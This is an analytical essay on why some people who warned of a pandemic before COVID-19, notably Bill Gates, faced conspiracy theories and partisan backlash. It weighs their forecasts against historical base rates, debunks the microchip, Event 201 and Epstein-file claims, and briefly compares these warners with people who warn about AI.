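# Backlash against people who warned of a pandemic before COVID-19, and whether AI warners face the same

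## What the pandemic warners said and how much credit a warning deserves

In the two decades before COVID-19, many scientists, officials and philanthropists warned publicly that a serious outbreak of infectious disease was coming and that governments were unprepared. After the pandemic began, some of them faced accusations that they had planned it, and American trust in the best known of them split along party lines. Others kept their posts and audiences and met little hostility. Their experience is a recent precedent for AI warners, who publicly warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm.

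A warner is someone who said publicly, before the event, that a particular kind of disaster was likely and that preparation was inadequate. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, co-chaired a foundation that spends heavily on global health. Anthony Fauci had directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases since 1984. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist, directs the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy at the University of Minnesota. Peter Daszak, a disease ecologist, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation that studied animal viruses that can infect people. Planners at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Event 201, a tabletop exercise, in which officials and experts discuss how they would respond to an invented crisis.

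The main events run from the Ebola epidemic to the declaration of a pandemic:

- **2014–2016:** Ebola spreads through West Africa and kills more than 10,000 people by March 2015.
- **March 2015:** Gates gives a TED talk in Vancouver on the world's lack of readiness for an epidemic and publishes an article on the same theme.
- **January 2017:** Fauci speaks on pandemic preparedness at Georgetown University, ten days before Donald Trump takes office.
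- **February 2018:** The World Health Organization (WHO) adds "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen not yet known to infect people, to its research priorities.
- **18 October 2019:** The Johns Hopkins planners hold Event 201 in New York.
- **31 December 2019:** Health authorities in Wuhan issue their first public statement on the new disease and report 27 cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*.
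- **January 2020:** China publishes the virus's genetic sequence by 11 January. Osterholm warns of a potential pandemic on 20 January.
- **11 March 2020:** WHO declares a pandemic.

### Three separate claims

People who look back on these warnings often merge three claims: that a pandemic will come at some point, that the world has not prepared for one, and that a specific virus will cause one around a specific time. Someone who gives a generic warning makes the first claim without naming the pathogen, the place or the date.

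In *Chronicle of a Pandemic Foretold*, Osterholm and Olshaker (2020) used hurricanes to distinguish two kinds of warning. A forecast that a Category 5 storm will one day hit New Orleans is a reason to build levees, while a particular storm tracked across the Atlantic is a reason to evacuate. Nearly all the famous pandemic warnings were of the first, general kind.

Gates (2015) wrote in *The Ebola Crisis Was Terrible. But Next Time Could Be Much Worse* that, of everything that could kill more than 10 million people in the coming years, an epidemic was by far the most likely. He gave influenza as an example of a disease that spreads more easily than Ebola, but gave no date for an epidemic. Most of the article was about readiness, including problems such as missing disease surveillance, paper case records and slow tests. By 2018 he thought the next threat might well be an unknown pathogen rather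 than influenza, according to KVIA's *Trump says the pandemic crisis was ‘unforeseen’*.

Fauci told his Georgetown audience to expect a "surprise outbreak". Snopes' *Did Fauci Warn Trump in 2017 That a ‘Surprise Outbreak’ Was Coming?* points out that this was broader than a forecast of a deadly pandemic in the United States. He based the warning on his 32 years in office, during which every administration had faced some new infection. He was equally general about Disease X a year later, telling CNN (2018) that what strikes is more often than not something nobody anticipated. WHO's *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts* states that its list, which includes Disease X, does not indicate the most likely causes of the next epidemic.

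The Johns Hopkins planners invented a coronavirus for their exercise on pandemic readiness, two months before a real one appeared. They told participants that the scenario was not a prediction, and repeated this in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) after people began asking questions.

Virologists came closest to the specific claim. *Review of Bats and SARS* (Wang, Shi, Daszak and colleagues, 2006) said that bats could give rise to further outbreaks of different coronaviruses. *Bat Coronaviruses in China* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology nine months before the first reported COVID-19 cases. It said that future outbreaks resembling SARS or MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, were highly likely to start in bats, with an increased probability that this would happen in China. The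 2019 paper thus named a family of viruses, a host and a country, but it gave no date and did not say that the outbreak would spread worldwide. Daszak acknowledged in February 2020, in an essay available as Daily Trust's *Welcome to the age of pandemics*, that scientists know roughly where pandemics originate but not exactly when the next will happen.

Osterholm did make the specific claim, on 20 January 2020, when the virus's genome had been published and the virus was already spreading. His long-range record is more mixed. In a 2005 essay he named H5N1 bird flu as a possible trigger, as CIDRAP News' *Foreign Affairs focuses pandemic threat* (2005) reports, and H5N1 has not caused a human pandemic since. But he also wrote, in the essay's Spanish version, *En previsión de la próxima pandemia* (Osterholm, 2005), that a pandemic was unavoidable and that scientists could not know when it would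 come or how severe it would be.

General warnings like these were also common. When President Trump said in March 2020 that "nobody knew" a pandemic of this size would come, fact-checkers could point to many earlier warnings. *Contrary to Trump's Claim, A Pandemic Was Widely Expected at Some Point* (2020) cites a 2012 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which called a future pandemic possibly "virtually certain" but its timing and severity uncertain. US intelligence agencies gave similar warnings in their annual threat assessments for 2018 and 2019. So did the official responsible for biodefence preparedness on Trump's National Security Council. Gates and Fauci were repeating what most specialists already believed to much larger audiences.

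### A worked example

How surprising was it that the hazard claim came true? The base rate, meaning how often a kind of event has happened in the past, gives a rough answer. Between 1918 and 2019 there were four influenza pandemics, which began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Four events in 102 years make a rate of about 0.039 a year. If the rate is constant and each pandemic is independent of the last, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

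P = 1 − e^(−0.039 × *t*)

Judging only by the dates of past pandemics, the chance of a new one is about 18% over five years and about 69% over thirty. Someone who said in 2015 that a pandemic would arrive within a generation was therefore more likely than not to be right.

Other ways of counting change the figures but not that conclusion. *Prepararsi alla prossima pandemia* (Osterholm, 2005), the Italian version of the same essay, counts ten influenza pandemics in 300 years. *Global health 2050* (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024), a report of a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, adds two global coronavirus outbreaks to the four influenza pandemics. One can also object that starting the count in 1918, a pandemic year, makes pandemics look more frequent.

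| What is counted | Rate per year | At least one in 5 years | At least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four influenza pandemics, 1918–2019 | 0.039 | 18% | 69% |
| The same record from 1919, so three pandemics | 0.030 | 14% | 59% |
| Osterholm's ten in 300 years | 0.033 | 15% | 63% |
| Four influenza pandemics and two coronavirus outbreaks, 1918–2019 | 0.059 | 25% | 83% |

Four events give only a rough estimate of the rate. A standard 95% interval for the first row is about 0.011 to 0.10 a year, so the five-year chance could be anywhere from 5% to 39%. The estimate also assumes a constant rate, which is a simplification. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled a record of epidemics since 1600 and found that the number per year varied ninefold, with long periods of many epidemics and long periods of few.

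The formula also leaves out severity, which matters more. It counts the 2009 pandemic the same as the far deadlier one of 1918, while Gates was talking about more than 10 million deaths. Estimates for disasters that large are lower, and they vary. Before COVID-19, *Pandemic risk* cited insurance modelling that put the chance of an influenza outbreak on the 1918 scale at 0.5% to 1.0% a year, or 14% to 26% over thirty years. Jamison and colleagues, writing after COVID-19, report simulations that give 2% to 3% a year for a pandemic with 25 million deaths or more, or roughly 45% to 60% over thirty years. Based on the older figures, a reader of Gates's article could reasonably think such a disaster quite possible in their lifetime, but not that it was due.

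Fauci's forecast of a "surprise outbreak" was much more likely to come true. Marani and colleagues list 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, about 1.1 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a four-year presidential term is about 99%, and in a quiet period with a third of that rate it would still be 78%. Many of the listed epidemics killed fewer than 10,000 people, but Fauci's forecast was loose enough to include them. Jeremy Konyndyk, who had run US foreign disaster assistance under President Obama, observed in 2017 that every president since at least Ronald Reagan had dealt with a major unexpected outbreak. The chance of an influenza pandemic in a given four-year term was only about one in seven.

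### What a correct forecast earns

A fair way to score these forecasts is to ask how often someone who knew only the base rate would have got them right. That person would almost always be right to predict a surprise outbreak within one term, so Fauci's success shows next to nothing about his forecasting skill. They would be right about two times in three to predict a pandemic within thirty years. It would have been much harder to predict in 2015 that a coronavirus would start spreading around the world in 2019, and none of the famous warners did. Two global coronavirus outbreaks in a century put the odds of that at about one in fifty, so anyone who had predicted it would deserve close scrutiny, either as a forecaster of rare skill or for some other reason.

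Failed alarms should also count when judging how much credit the warners deserve. Laurie Garrett, a global health writer who contributed to the same 2005 issue of *Foreign Affairs* as Osterholm, used the 1976 swine flu to illustrate the risk of naming a date, since the feared pandemic never came. Many people had stopped listening because of failed alarms like this. Inquirer's *Pandemic panics*, a column of 15 February 2020, listed SARS, H1N1, Ebola, MERS, Zika and the new coronavirus as occasions for "mass hysteria". WHO declared the pandemic 25 days later. The columnist was badly wrong about the new coronavirus, but had noticed a real weakness in generic warnings, which can never be proved wrong because they have no deadline. People still make such warnings. George Gao, who led China's disease control agency when COVID-19 began, says in *Will the next pandemic be caused by coronavirus again?*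 that the next pandemic will definitely come, perhaps tomorrow and perhaps decades from now.

The warners deserve more credit for their claim about readiness, because it was specific enough that events could have proved it wrong. In 2005 Osterholm predicted that masks and ventilators would run short, that trade in essential goods would falter and that no vaccine would exist for the first several months. All of this happened in 2020. He also predicted that the global economy would shut down, which overstated what happened. A record like that shows that a person understands the hazard and the systems meant to contain it, and is a good reason to consult them before the next outbreak.

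### Foreseeing a hazard and knowing the response

A correct warning of a pandemic is a weaker reason to follow the same person's advice on what to do during one. The warners agreed about the danger, but each emphasized a different remedy. Gates wanted a global institution with surveillance, trained reserves and faster approval of drugs and vaccines. According to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Global Health Experts Advise Advance Planning for Inevitable Pandemic* (2017), Fauci asked for a standing emergency fund after waiting from February to September 2016 for Congress to fund the response to Zika. Osterholm called for detailed operational plans and the capacity to vaccinate the whole world within months. Daszak gave priority to finding and sequencing unknown animal viruses. These proposals can be combined, but they compete for money, and COVID-19 did not show which of them would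 have helped most.

The warnings also did not settle the disputes of 2020 and 2021 over how long to close schools, when to order people to stay at home, and whom to protect first. Four years on, Jamison and colleagues still asked for more research on such measures and on how to end them safely. They concluded that many countries had not protected the most vulnerable enough and had overprotected young children, to the children's "significant detriment". Such choices depend on facts about the virus that no one had in 2015, and on how much schooling or income a society will give up to prevent a death. Expertise in a hazard helps establish the facts but gives no special authority over the trade-off.

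Results also varied widely among governments with access to the same warnings. Jamison and colleagues found that deaths during the emergency exceeded the number expected without a pandemic by 3.8% in Japan and 26% in Russia. They credit much of the best performers' success to acting early, isolating infected people and quarantining their contacts, with support for those who had to stay at home.

### The question

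People who publicly show sound knowledge of a hazard, and whom events then prove right, would normally gain standing. Some of the pandemic warners gained it only briefly or not at all, and there are several competing explanations.

One explanation for the backlash is that people believe foreknowledge theories, which claim that a person who predicted an event must have planned it or known of a plan. These theories treat a generic warning as if it had been a specific one. Another explanation is polarization, a widening gap between the supporters of rival parties in what they believe or whom they trust. Party leaders and allied media give their supporters partisan cues, which are signals about whom to trust. A warner who takes part in government policy may become a target of these cues, however good the original forecast was.

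Other explanations concern the warner's position and conduct. A warner may have a stake in the response to the warning, meaning money, office, funding or reputation to gain or lose. Daszak's organisation worked on the viruses he warned about, and its work became entangled in a dispute over gain-of-function research. This research involves experiments that give a virus new or stronger abilities, although scientists and officials disagree about the exact definition. AI warners who work for AI companies face a similar suspicion that they want regulatory capture, which means bending rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Some warners also made real mistakes once the pandemic had begun, and a correct forecast does not excuse those mistakes.

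These explanations differ on which warners should have faced the most hostility. If correct prediction alone provoked it, Osterholm should have faced about as much as Fauci. If party conflict, power over policy, stakes or mistakes provoked it, the warners most exposed to those should have faced the most. So we need to explain why being right did not bring some warners lasting authority, and identify those for whom it did.

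## How Bill Gates's 2015 talk became material for conspiracy theories

Gates gave his talk on 18 March 2015 at TED, a conference that posts its short lectures online, and published his article on Ebola the same day. In *The next outbreak?* (Gates, 2015), he argued that governments had spent heavily on deterring nuclear war but very little on stopping epidemics. He thought luck had helped limit the deaths from Ebola, because the virus does not spread through the air, most patients are too ill to leave their beds by the time they can infect others, and it had largely stayed out of cities. He said a virus would be far worse if people could carry it onto a plane or into a market while they still felt well. He showed a model in which an epidemic like the 1918 influenza killed 33 million people in less than a year, and said the next virus could come from nature or bioterrorism.

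Gates modelled his proposed response on armies. *Bill Gates on a global epidemic* (Lashinsky, 2015) reported on the day of the talk that he wanted earlier detection of outbreaks, a paid reserve of health workers who could travel to them quickly, and joint work between medical staff and the military. He also wanted "germ games", in which officials would practise for an epidemic as soldiers practise for war. He called the cost modest compared with the $3 trillion that a global epidemic could cost the world economy. In 2026 people would treat a proposal for a pandemic simulation as proof of a secret plan, although Gates had publicly asked governments to run such simulations in 2015.

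The talk had a fairly small audience at first. An undated copy of its TED page, probably from before the pandemic, lists 3.3 million views. The BBC's *How Bill Gates became the voodoo doll of Covid conspiracies* put the total in 2020 at more than 64 million. If the two counts are comparable, about one view in twenty came before the pandemic. Gates later said that 90% of the views came too late.

### From praise to accusation

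Some of the people who exaggerated the talk in 2020 were admirers. On 15 March, four days after WHO declared a pandemic, a Facebook user posted a clip of it and claimed that Gates "told us about the coronavirus in 2015". In *Bill Gates warned in 2015 that we were unprepared*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, O'Rourke (2020) found that he had never used the word "coronavirus". She still rated the post "Mostly True" because his remarks about a virus that spreads before people feel ill sounded prescient. The World Economic Forum (2020) also quoted the talk that month as a warning that the world had ignored.

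The Facebook post praised Gates, but it made his general warning seem specific. Anyone who believed he had named the virus five years early had to explain how he knew. His accusers accepted his admirers' version of the talk and added a sinister explanation.

The microchip story began three days later, on 18 March, when Gates answered questions on Reddit. Asked how businesses could keep running while people stayed apart, he said that digital certificates would eventually show who had recovered, been tested recently or, once a vaccine existed, received it. He did not mention implants. Within days, websites and video makers had combined this remark with a study that his foundation had funded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019. The study looked at whether an invisible pattern of dye, placed under the skin along with a vaccine, could store a patient's vaccination history. The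 websites and videos claimed that the vaccine would contain a tracking chip. One video making this claim drew nearly two million views on YouTube, according to the BBC.

A certificate, the dye and a tracking chip are three different things. A certificate is a record that someone carries and chooses to show. The dye is a record in the skin that a health worker would need a special device to read, and it was meant for places where people lose their paper cards. A tracking chip would need a power source and a transmitter, and neither the remark nor the study involved one. The certificates that governments issued in 2021 were mostly QR codes on a phone or paper. Many people objected to them over privacy or pressure to get vaccinated, which were reasonable concerns.

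On 14 April Donald Trump announced that the United States would halt its funding of WHO while his administration reviewed how the organisation had handled the outbreak. Gates wrote on Twitter the next day that doing this during a health crisis was as dangerous as it sounded. The New York Times' *Bill Gates, at Odds With Trump on Virus, Becomes a Right-Wing Target* reported that the 2015 talk had gained 25 million new views on YouTube in a few weeks. Anti-vaccine activists, right-wing pundits and followers of QAnon, a movement that believes a secret ring of child abusers controls governments, were presenting the video as evidence that Gates had planned to use a pandemic to take control of the global health system.

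The microchip story was already spreading in March, before Gates criticized Trump's decision, so the quarrel cannot have started it. But the quarrel gave Trump's supporters a partisan reason to distrust Gates just as the accusations were reaching a mass audience.

The New York Times and Zignal Labs, a media analysis company, counted 1.2 million mentions of theories linking Gates to the virus on television and social media between February and April. Some of the people who mentioned the theories were probably mocking or correcting them, so the count doesn't measure belief. In some of the many versions the BBC found, Gates's foundation had killed thousands of children in vaccine trials in Africa and India, or had put abortion drugs into a tetanus vaccine in Kenya. In others, Gates was working with China's Communist Party to reduce the world's population. These stories have little to do with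 the 2015 talk. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist at the University of Miami who studies conspiracy theories, told the BBC that people chose Gates because he is rich and famous. They had earlier told similar stories about George Soros, the Koch brothers and the Rockefellers, none of whom was known for warning about a pandemic.

### How many people believed it

In May 2020 the polling company YouGov asked Americans, on behalf of Yahoo News, whether Gates wanted to use a COVID-19 vaccine to implant microchips under people's skin. More than a quarter believed he did, including 44% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats. Among people who named Fox News as their main source of television news, half believed it.

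The 25-point gap between the parties, two months after the story appeared, suggests that partisan cues helped it spread. But nearly one in five Democrats also believed it, even though their party's leaders had given them no reason to. There is no pre-pandemic baseline for measuring change, because the question would have made no sense then. The poll question was also about microchips, and someone could believe that claim without believing that Gates had planned the outbreak, or the reverse.

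Gates mostly responded with surprise and worry. He told the BBC that he and his wife were "just giving money away", that this had nothing to do with chips, and that "you almost have to laugh sometimes". He hoped 80% of the population would take a vaccine, but feared that people who had heard it was a plot would refuse it, allowing the disease to keep killing people. His foundation, which had by then committed $300 million to fighting COVID-19, said the false claims could damage public health.

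### Serious criticism of his influence

Other critics objected to Gates's power over global health for reasons unrelated to microchips or plots, and some had done so for years.

Critics object that WHO's reliance on private money allows a donor to shape priorities that governments should set together. The fixed dues that member states pay cover less than a fifth of WHO's budget. Most of the rest comes from voluntary gifts, which donors usually reserve for particular programmes. In 2018 and 2019 the Gates Foundation supplied roughly a tenth of WHO's funds, second only to the US government. Arata Kochi, then head of WHO's malaria programme, complained in a memo that became public in 2008 that the foundation's dominance of malaria research risked stifling a diversity of views among scientists. Defenders reply that much of the money went to work that governments had underfunded, above all the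 campaign to eradicate polio. As head of such a large donor, Gates knew better than most people what Trump's cut would do, but he also had a stake in WHO when he objected to it.

A second dispute was over patents. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to waive intellectual property rights on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, so that more companies could make them. Gates opposed the waiver. He told Sky News in April 2021 that the world had few factories able to make vaccines safely, and that patents were not holding production back. His foundation had also urged Oxford University to find a large commercial partner for its vaccine, after Oxford talked of licensing it openly. In May 2021, a day after the US government backed a waiver, the foundation said it would support a narrow one for the length of the pandemic.

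The central question is whether patents or know-how limited the supply, and the history of Moderna's vaccine partly supports both sides. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, and no rival quickly brought a copy to market. This fits Gates's view that permission alone would not have produced many more doses. But in early 2022 Afrigen, a South African company in a WHO-backed programme, made a laboratory-scale copy without Moderna's help. If a small company could do that, earlier sharing of know-how, which critics also demanded, might have let more countries make vaccines sooner.

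The third complaint is about accountability. Voters can remove a government that runs a bad health policy, but nobody outside a private foundation can remove its trustees. In 2020 the Gates Foundation's only trustees were Gates, his wife Melinda and the investor Warren Buffett. The foundation added outside trustees in 2022.

Gates partly answered his critics under questioning, according to the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *Interview of William H. Gates, III* (2026). When a congresswoman referred to the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund as his ventures, he replied that both were independent organisations and that Gavi had many other donors. He said the vaccines Gavi buys were the main reason child deaths had fallen from 10 million a year to below 5 million. He also said the United States should tax very rich people, including him, far more. These are good points about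 results and the limits of his control, but they don't settle the critics' question of who should decide how to spend such sums on public health, since a donor can do a great deal of good and still be accountable to almost nobody.

### The Epstein files and the "pandemic simulation"

Conspiracy theorists gained new material on 30 January 2026, when the US Department of Justice released more than three million pages from its investigations of Jeffrey Epstein. Epstein, a financier, had pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor and died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. The files include calendar entries for Epstein's meetings with Gates, emails between them about philanthropy, and photographs, according to the Associated Press' *Bill Gates arrives for testimony in a congressional panel's Jeffrey Epstein investigation* (2026).

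Social media users searched the release for mentions of pandemics. The Quint, an Indian news site, found posts based on a 2015 email to Epstein with a draft agenda for a meeting on pandemic preparedness. It also found an AI-generated video of Gates and Epstein together in a laboratory. Its reporters found no message from before 2020 that discussed COVID-19. Other users shared footage that supposedly showed a rehearsal for the pandemic. Part of it came from an Israeli hospital's promotional film, shot in March 2021, and the rest from a wedding in July 2020.

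The most discussed item was an email from 2017 that mentioned a "strain pandemic simulation". Fact-checkers disagreed about whether it was in the files. Fact Crescendo's *No evidence from the Epstein files* rated the claim false. Fact Crescendo reported searching the department's database for words such as "pandemic", "simulation" and "strain" together with Gates's name, and finding nothing that linked Gates and Epstein to the subject. But *Fact Check* (2026), from the Indonesian news outlet Tempo, reported finding the email under two record numbers, EFTA02381427 and EFTA02657725.

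Tempo's account is more convincing because it gives the email's subject line, date and times, along with record numbers that anyone can look up. A search can fail because it uses the wrong terms, and a search for a name could also fail here because the department had blacked out some of the names and addresses in these records. So the email is real, but it shows much less than people have claimed.

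Someone emailed the proposal to Gates and his aide Larry Cohen at 5:31 p.m. on 3 March 2017, under the subject line "bgc3 Deliverables and Scope". Gates's private office was called bgC3 until 2018. The sender's name is blacked out, so it is unclear whether the proposal came from inside the office or from someone who hoped to work for it. It set out five pieces of work, on subjects including neurotechnology and health in the United States. The fifth was to provide further recommendations or technical specifications for the simulation. At 10:33 that evening someone forwarded the email to Epstein, who replied "ok" five minutes later.

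Someone proposed work on a pandemic simulation to Gates's office, and Epstein saw the proposal within hours. The email does not name a virus or a date. It also does not show that Gates accepted the proposal, that anyone carried out the simulation, or that anyone intended to release a pathogen. Tempo took the odd phrase "strain pandemic simulation" to mean modelling how a hypothetical new strain would spread. Windhu Purnomo, an epidemiologist at Airlangga University, told its reporters that such exercises are routine and compared them to earthquake drills. Less than five months before the email, Britain had held a three-day exercise on pandemic influenza with more than 950 participants. Gates had called for simulations in his 2015 TED talk, so his office's interest in one was not a secret.

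Reports of Gates's denial have added to the confusion. He told the Australian channel 9News on 4 February 2026 that "that email was never sent" and that it was false. Tempo quoted this as if he were talking about the 2017 email. As Fact Crescendo explains, he was talking about notes Epstein had written to himself in July 2013, which made lurid claims about Gates's private life. His denial therefore doesn't explain the 2017 email.

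### The strongest version of the theory

A more careful version of the accusation is that a small network had arranged to profit from a pandemic before it came. The newsletter writer sayerji makes this claim in *The Epstein Files Illuminate a 20-Year Architecture Behind Pandemics*, arguing that there are too many connections for coincidence, but concedes that the files do not prove anyone made or released COVID-19. The article's evidence includes 2011 emails in which Epstein advised the bank JPMorgan on a charitable fund that would raise money for vaccines, a 2017 email from Gates's former science adviser that named pandemics as a good cause for such funds, the simulation proposal, and the Event 201 exercise that Gates's foundation co-hosted in 2019.

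This argument is weak because of how the evidence was gathered. Pandemic preparedness was ordinary work by then, as the newsletter's author accepts, and dozens of institutions with no link to Epstein ran simulations and paid for vaccine research. Epstein collected contacts in science, finance and diplomacy, so anyone who searches three million pages of his papers for the word "pandemic" should expect to find it, whether or not there was a plot. A similar search for "energy" or "climate" would probably find as many connections.

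Some of the newsletter's own details also count against it. In March 2015, nine days before the TED talk, the Gates Foundation refused to pay for a meeting on pandemics that the newsletter presents as part of the network's work. The newsletter also treats the World Bank's pandemic bonds as a way to make money from disaster, but investors in those bonds had good reason to hope there would be no pandemic. They earned high interest as long as none occurred, and lost their money when COVID-19 arrived and the bonds paid out about $196 million.

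It does raise one fair question, though, which is whether charities should carry so much of the risk for private investors. A briefing in the files describes a fund for new drugs and vaccines that aimed to earn investors 5% to 7%, while the Gates Foundation and its partners guaranteed 60% of their capital. Supporters would answer that few investors would otherwise pay for medicines whose buyers are poor. This disagreement is about how to finance medicine and does not depend on anyone having foreseen COVID-19.

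### What Gates told Congress

Gates gave a voluntary interview in Washington on 10 June 2026 to the House Oversight Committee, which was investigating Epstein's crimes and the government's handling of them. The interview lasted nearly six hours, according to GeekWire. Gates said that he met Epstein through an adviser in January 2011, and that Epstein claimed he could persuade wealthy clients to give billions of dollars to global health. They met five times over the next two years, then met or spoke by video five or six times in each of 2013 and 2014. No money came, and Gates said that he ended all contact in December 2014.

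Gates called the meetings "a grave error in judgment" and apologized for any credibility they had given Epstein. He had known from the start that Epstein had been convicted of a sexual crime, but had not looked into the details. Aware of the risk to his reputation, he turned down a 2013 invitation to an erotic show in Paris. He told the committee that being seen there with a man convicted of a sexual crime would have made the harm worse. He also agreed that his earlier public statement that he had met Epstein "solely" for philanthropic purposes was an oversimplification, because they had also discussed the terms on which his adviser would leave.

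Much of the questioning concerned Epstein's later efforts to regain access to Gates. Epstein had learned of Gates's extramarital affairs and hinted at what he knew. Gates testified, "I was not blackmailed," which ABC News' *Bill Gates told House panel Epstein was plotting to blackmail him* (2026) also reports. Epstein kept up the pressure long after 2014. Fortune (2026) describes an email he sent in April 2018 to Cohen, who was by then Gates's chief of staff.

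These contacts suggest how the simulation proposal might have reached Epstein more than two years after Gates stopped seeing him. A congressman asked Gates whether Epstein had received information about him through a former foundation employee who later did consulting work for Gates's private office. Gates replied that the emails suggested Epstein had, and that he had known nothing about it at the time. The exchange shows that Epstein could have had sources close to Gates's office without Gates's knowledge, but it doesn't show who forwarded the 2017 email.

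During Gates's interview for the official inquiry, Representative Lauren Boebert, a Republican from Colorado, also raised a milder form of the depopulation story that had spread on Facebook in 2020. She asked whether Epstein had tried to connect his interest in genetic engineering and population to Gates's vaccine programmes. Gates said the subject had never come up. When she spoke of his "population-related initiatives", he answered that buying vaccines for children had "nothing to do with population".

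### Why a real lapse helped a false theory

The meetings with Epstein are good evidence about Gates's judgment. He spent time with a man he knew was a convicted sex offender because he thought the money would be worth it. His representatives' first account of the meetings was also incomplete, which gives people a reason to be more cautious about his word. The Associated Press reports that nobody has accused Gates of wrongdoing in connection with Epstein, and that in March 2026 his foundation commissioned an outside review of its own contacts with Epstein.

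But Gates's meetings with Epstein are not evidence that he planned a pandemic. A fact supports a theory only if it is more likely to be true when the theory is true than when it is false. Many powerful men in finance, technology and politics associated with Epstein after his conviction, and almost nobody concludes that they were planning a pandemic. Gates's wish to raise money for global health explains the meetings just as well as a plot would. The case against the microchip story rests on what Gates wrote on Reddit and what the researchers made. Both are public, so the case doesn't depend on trusting him.

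The lapse helped the theory in a different way, by making the general picture look more plausible. In 2020, people who believed Gates was scheming in private with other powerful men had to imagine the meetings. Since January 2026, they have been able to point to calendar entries, photographs and his own apology. Because he did have private dealings that he was ashamed of, his denials do little to help, and claims that he hid something else no longer sound absurd, even though nothing in the files supports them.

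The Epstein files cannot explain how the backlash began, however, because the microchip story was almost six years old when they were released. The files revived a theory that already had believers, and added a separate and better-founded reason to doubt Gates's judgment. That doubt has since spread from his health work to his work on AI, as in the Axios headline *Gates confronts the Epstein questions hanging over his AI push* (August 2026).

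## How the Event 201 exercise was taken for a rehearsal

On 18 October 2019, ten weeks before the first reported cases of COVID-19, Gates's foundation helped to host one of the "germ games" he had asked for. The exercise, Event 201, lasted three and a half hours at the Pierre hotel in New York. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran it and hosted it with the foundation and the World Economic Forum. According to the center's *Event 201*, it was funded by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that has also paid for much research on the risks of AI. Nearly 130 invited guests attended, and anyone could watch a livestream. The organizers counted about 200 epidemics a year worldwide and named the exercise after the one that would grow into a severe pandemic.

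### The scenario and the advice

In the scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs and then to people on Brazilian pig farms. *CAPS*, the fact sheet on the invented disease (Adalja and Warmbrod, 2019), places the virus in the same family as SARS and MERS. The virus behaves much like SARS but spreads more easily, because people with mild symptoms can pass it on. It spreads quickly in crowded districts of South American megacities, and air travellers carry it to Portugal, the United States, China and then many other countries. Cases double every week at first, and no vaccine is available in the first year. After 18 months, 65 million people have died.

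Fifteen players had to lead the response. They watched pre-recorded news broadcasts, heard briefings and discussed medical supplies, travel and trade, finance, and communication. The players included former CIA deputy director Avril Haines, George Gao of China's disease control agency, and a senior official from its American counterpart. Others came from companies such as Marriott, Lufthansa, UPS and Johnson & Johnson. Gates was not a player, but the head of his foundation's global development programme was.

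The three hosts then published seven joint recommendations. Most were about preparations such as building international stockpiles, expanding vaccine manufacturing and agreeing how governments would use companies' logistics. The third was to keep travel and trade going even in a severe pandemic. The hosts warned that fear in past outbreaks had sometimes led to unjustified border measures and the closure of businesses that serve the public.

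This advice fits poorly with the idea that Event 201 was a rehearsal, because within five months governments around the world were closing borders and ordering shops to shut. The idea that the participants planned to profit also fits poorly with what happened to some of their companies. Johnson & Johnson did sell a COVID-19 vaccine, but Marriott lost most of its guests for months, and Lufthansa needed a €9 billion rescue from the German state.

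### Why the planners chose a coronavirus

Eric Toner, who led the exercise team and was the main writer of its storyline, told FactCheck.org that the centre wanted "one of the believable pathogens other than flu". *New ‘Plandemic’ Video Peddles Misinformation, Conspiracies* (2020) includes this interview and one with Donald Burke, an epidemiologist who had named coronaviruses as a serious threat in 1998 because they evolve quickly and had already caused epidemics in animals. The SARS outbreak supported his warning five years later. Specialists knew SARS would have been worse if it had spread more easily, and Toner's team made their fictional virus more transmissible than SARS.

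Planners make exercises realistic because an exercise is only useful if the players take it seriously. They choose a pathogen that specialists already fear, then add the problems that governments usually face in an outbreak. Toner said everything in the storyline had happened repeatedly in earlier epidemics, including travel bans and false rumours. The next real pandemic will probably come from the same short list of pathogens and bring many of the same problems, so a well-made exercise will often resemble it.

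The date is harder to explain in this way. At the highest of the pandemic rates worked out earlier, about 0.059 a year, the chance that a global outbreak would begin within three months of any one exercise is only about 1.5%. But Event 201 was one of many exercises. From January to August 2019 the US health department ran another, Crimson Contagion, about an influenza pandemic that began in China. Like Event 201, it matched COVID-19 only in part. Toner's team chose the right family of viruses but started the outbreak on the wrong continent. With so many exercises, it would have been more surprising if none had come shortly before the pandemic.

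Toner said that work on Event 201 began about 14 months ahead, in the summer of 2018. That also rules out one version of the foreknowledge theory, in which officials learned of the outbreak in autumn 2019 and hurried to practise for it. It does not rule out the bolder claim that someone had been planning the pandemic for years. The content of the exercise is the evidence against that claim, including the advice on travel and the many details that turned out wrong. Regulators authorized the first vaccines before the end of 2020, and WHO later estimated about 15 million deaths linked to the pandemic by the end of 2021, far fewer than the 65 million in the scenario.

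### The scenarios that did not come true

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists five tabletop exercises since 2001, counting those run by its predecessors. It also published SPARS, a written scenario for people who handle public communication in an emergency.

| Date | Name | Invented event | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | Dark Winter | Terrorists release smallpox in the United States | No smallpox attack |
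| January 2005 | Atlantic Storm | Bioterrorists attack countries on both sides of the Atlantic | No such attack |
| October 2017 | SPARS | A new coronavirus appears in a US city in 2025 | No such outbreak in 2025 |
| May 2018 | Clade X | A new virus kills 150 million people | No such virus |
| October 2019 | Event 201 | A new coronavirus spreads from Brazil | COVID-19, from China |
| October 2022 | Catastrophic Contagion | A new virus causes a severe pandemic in 2025 | No such pandemic |

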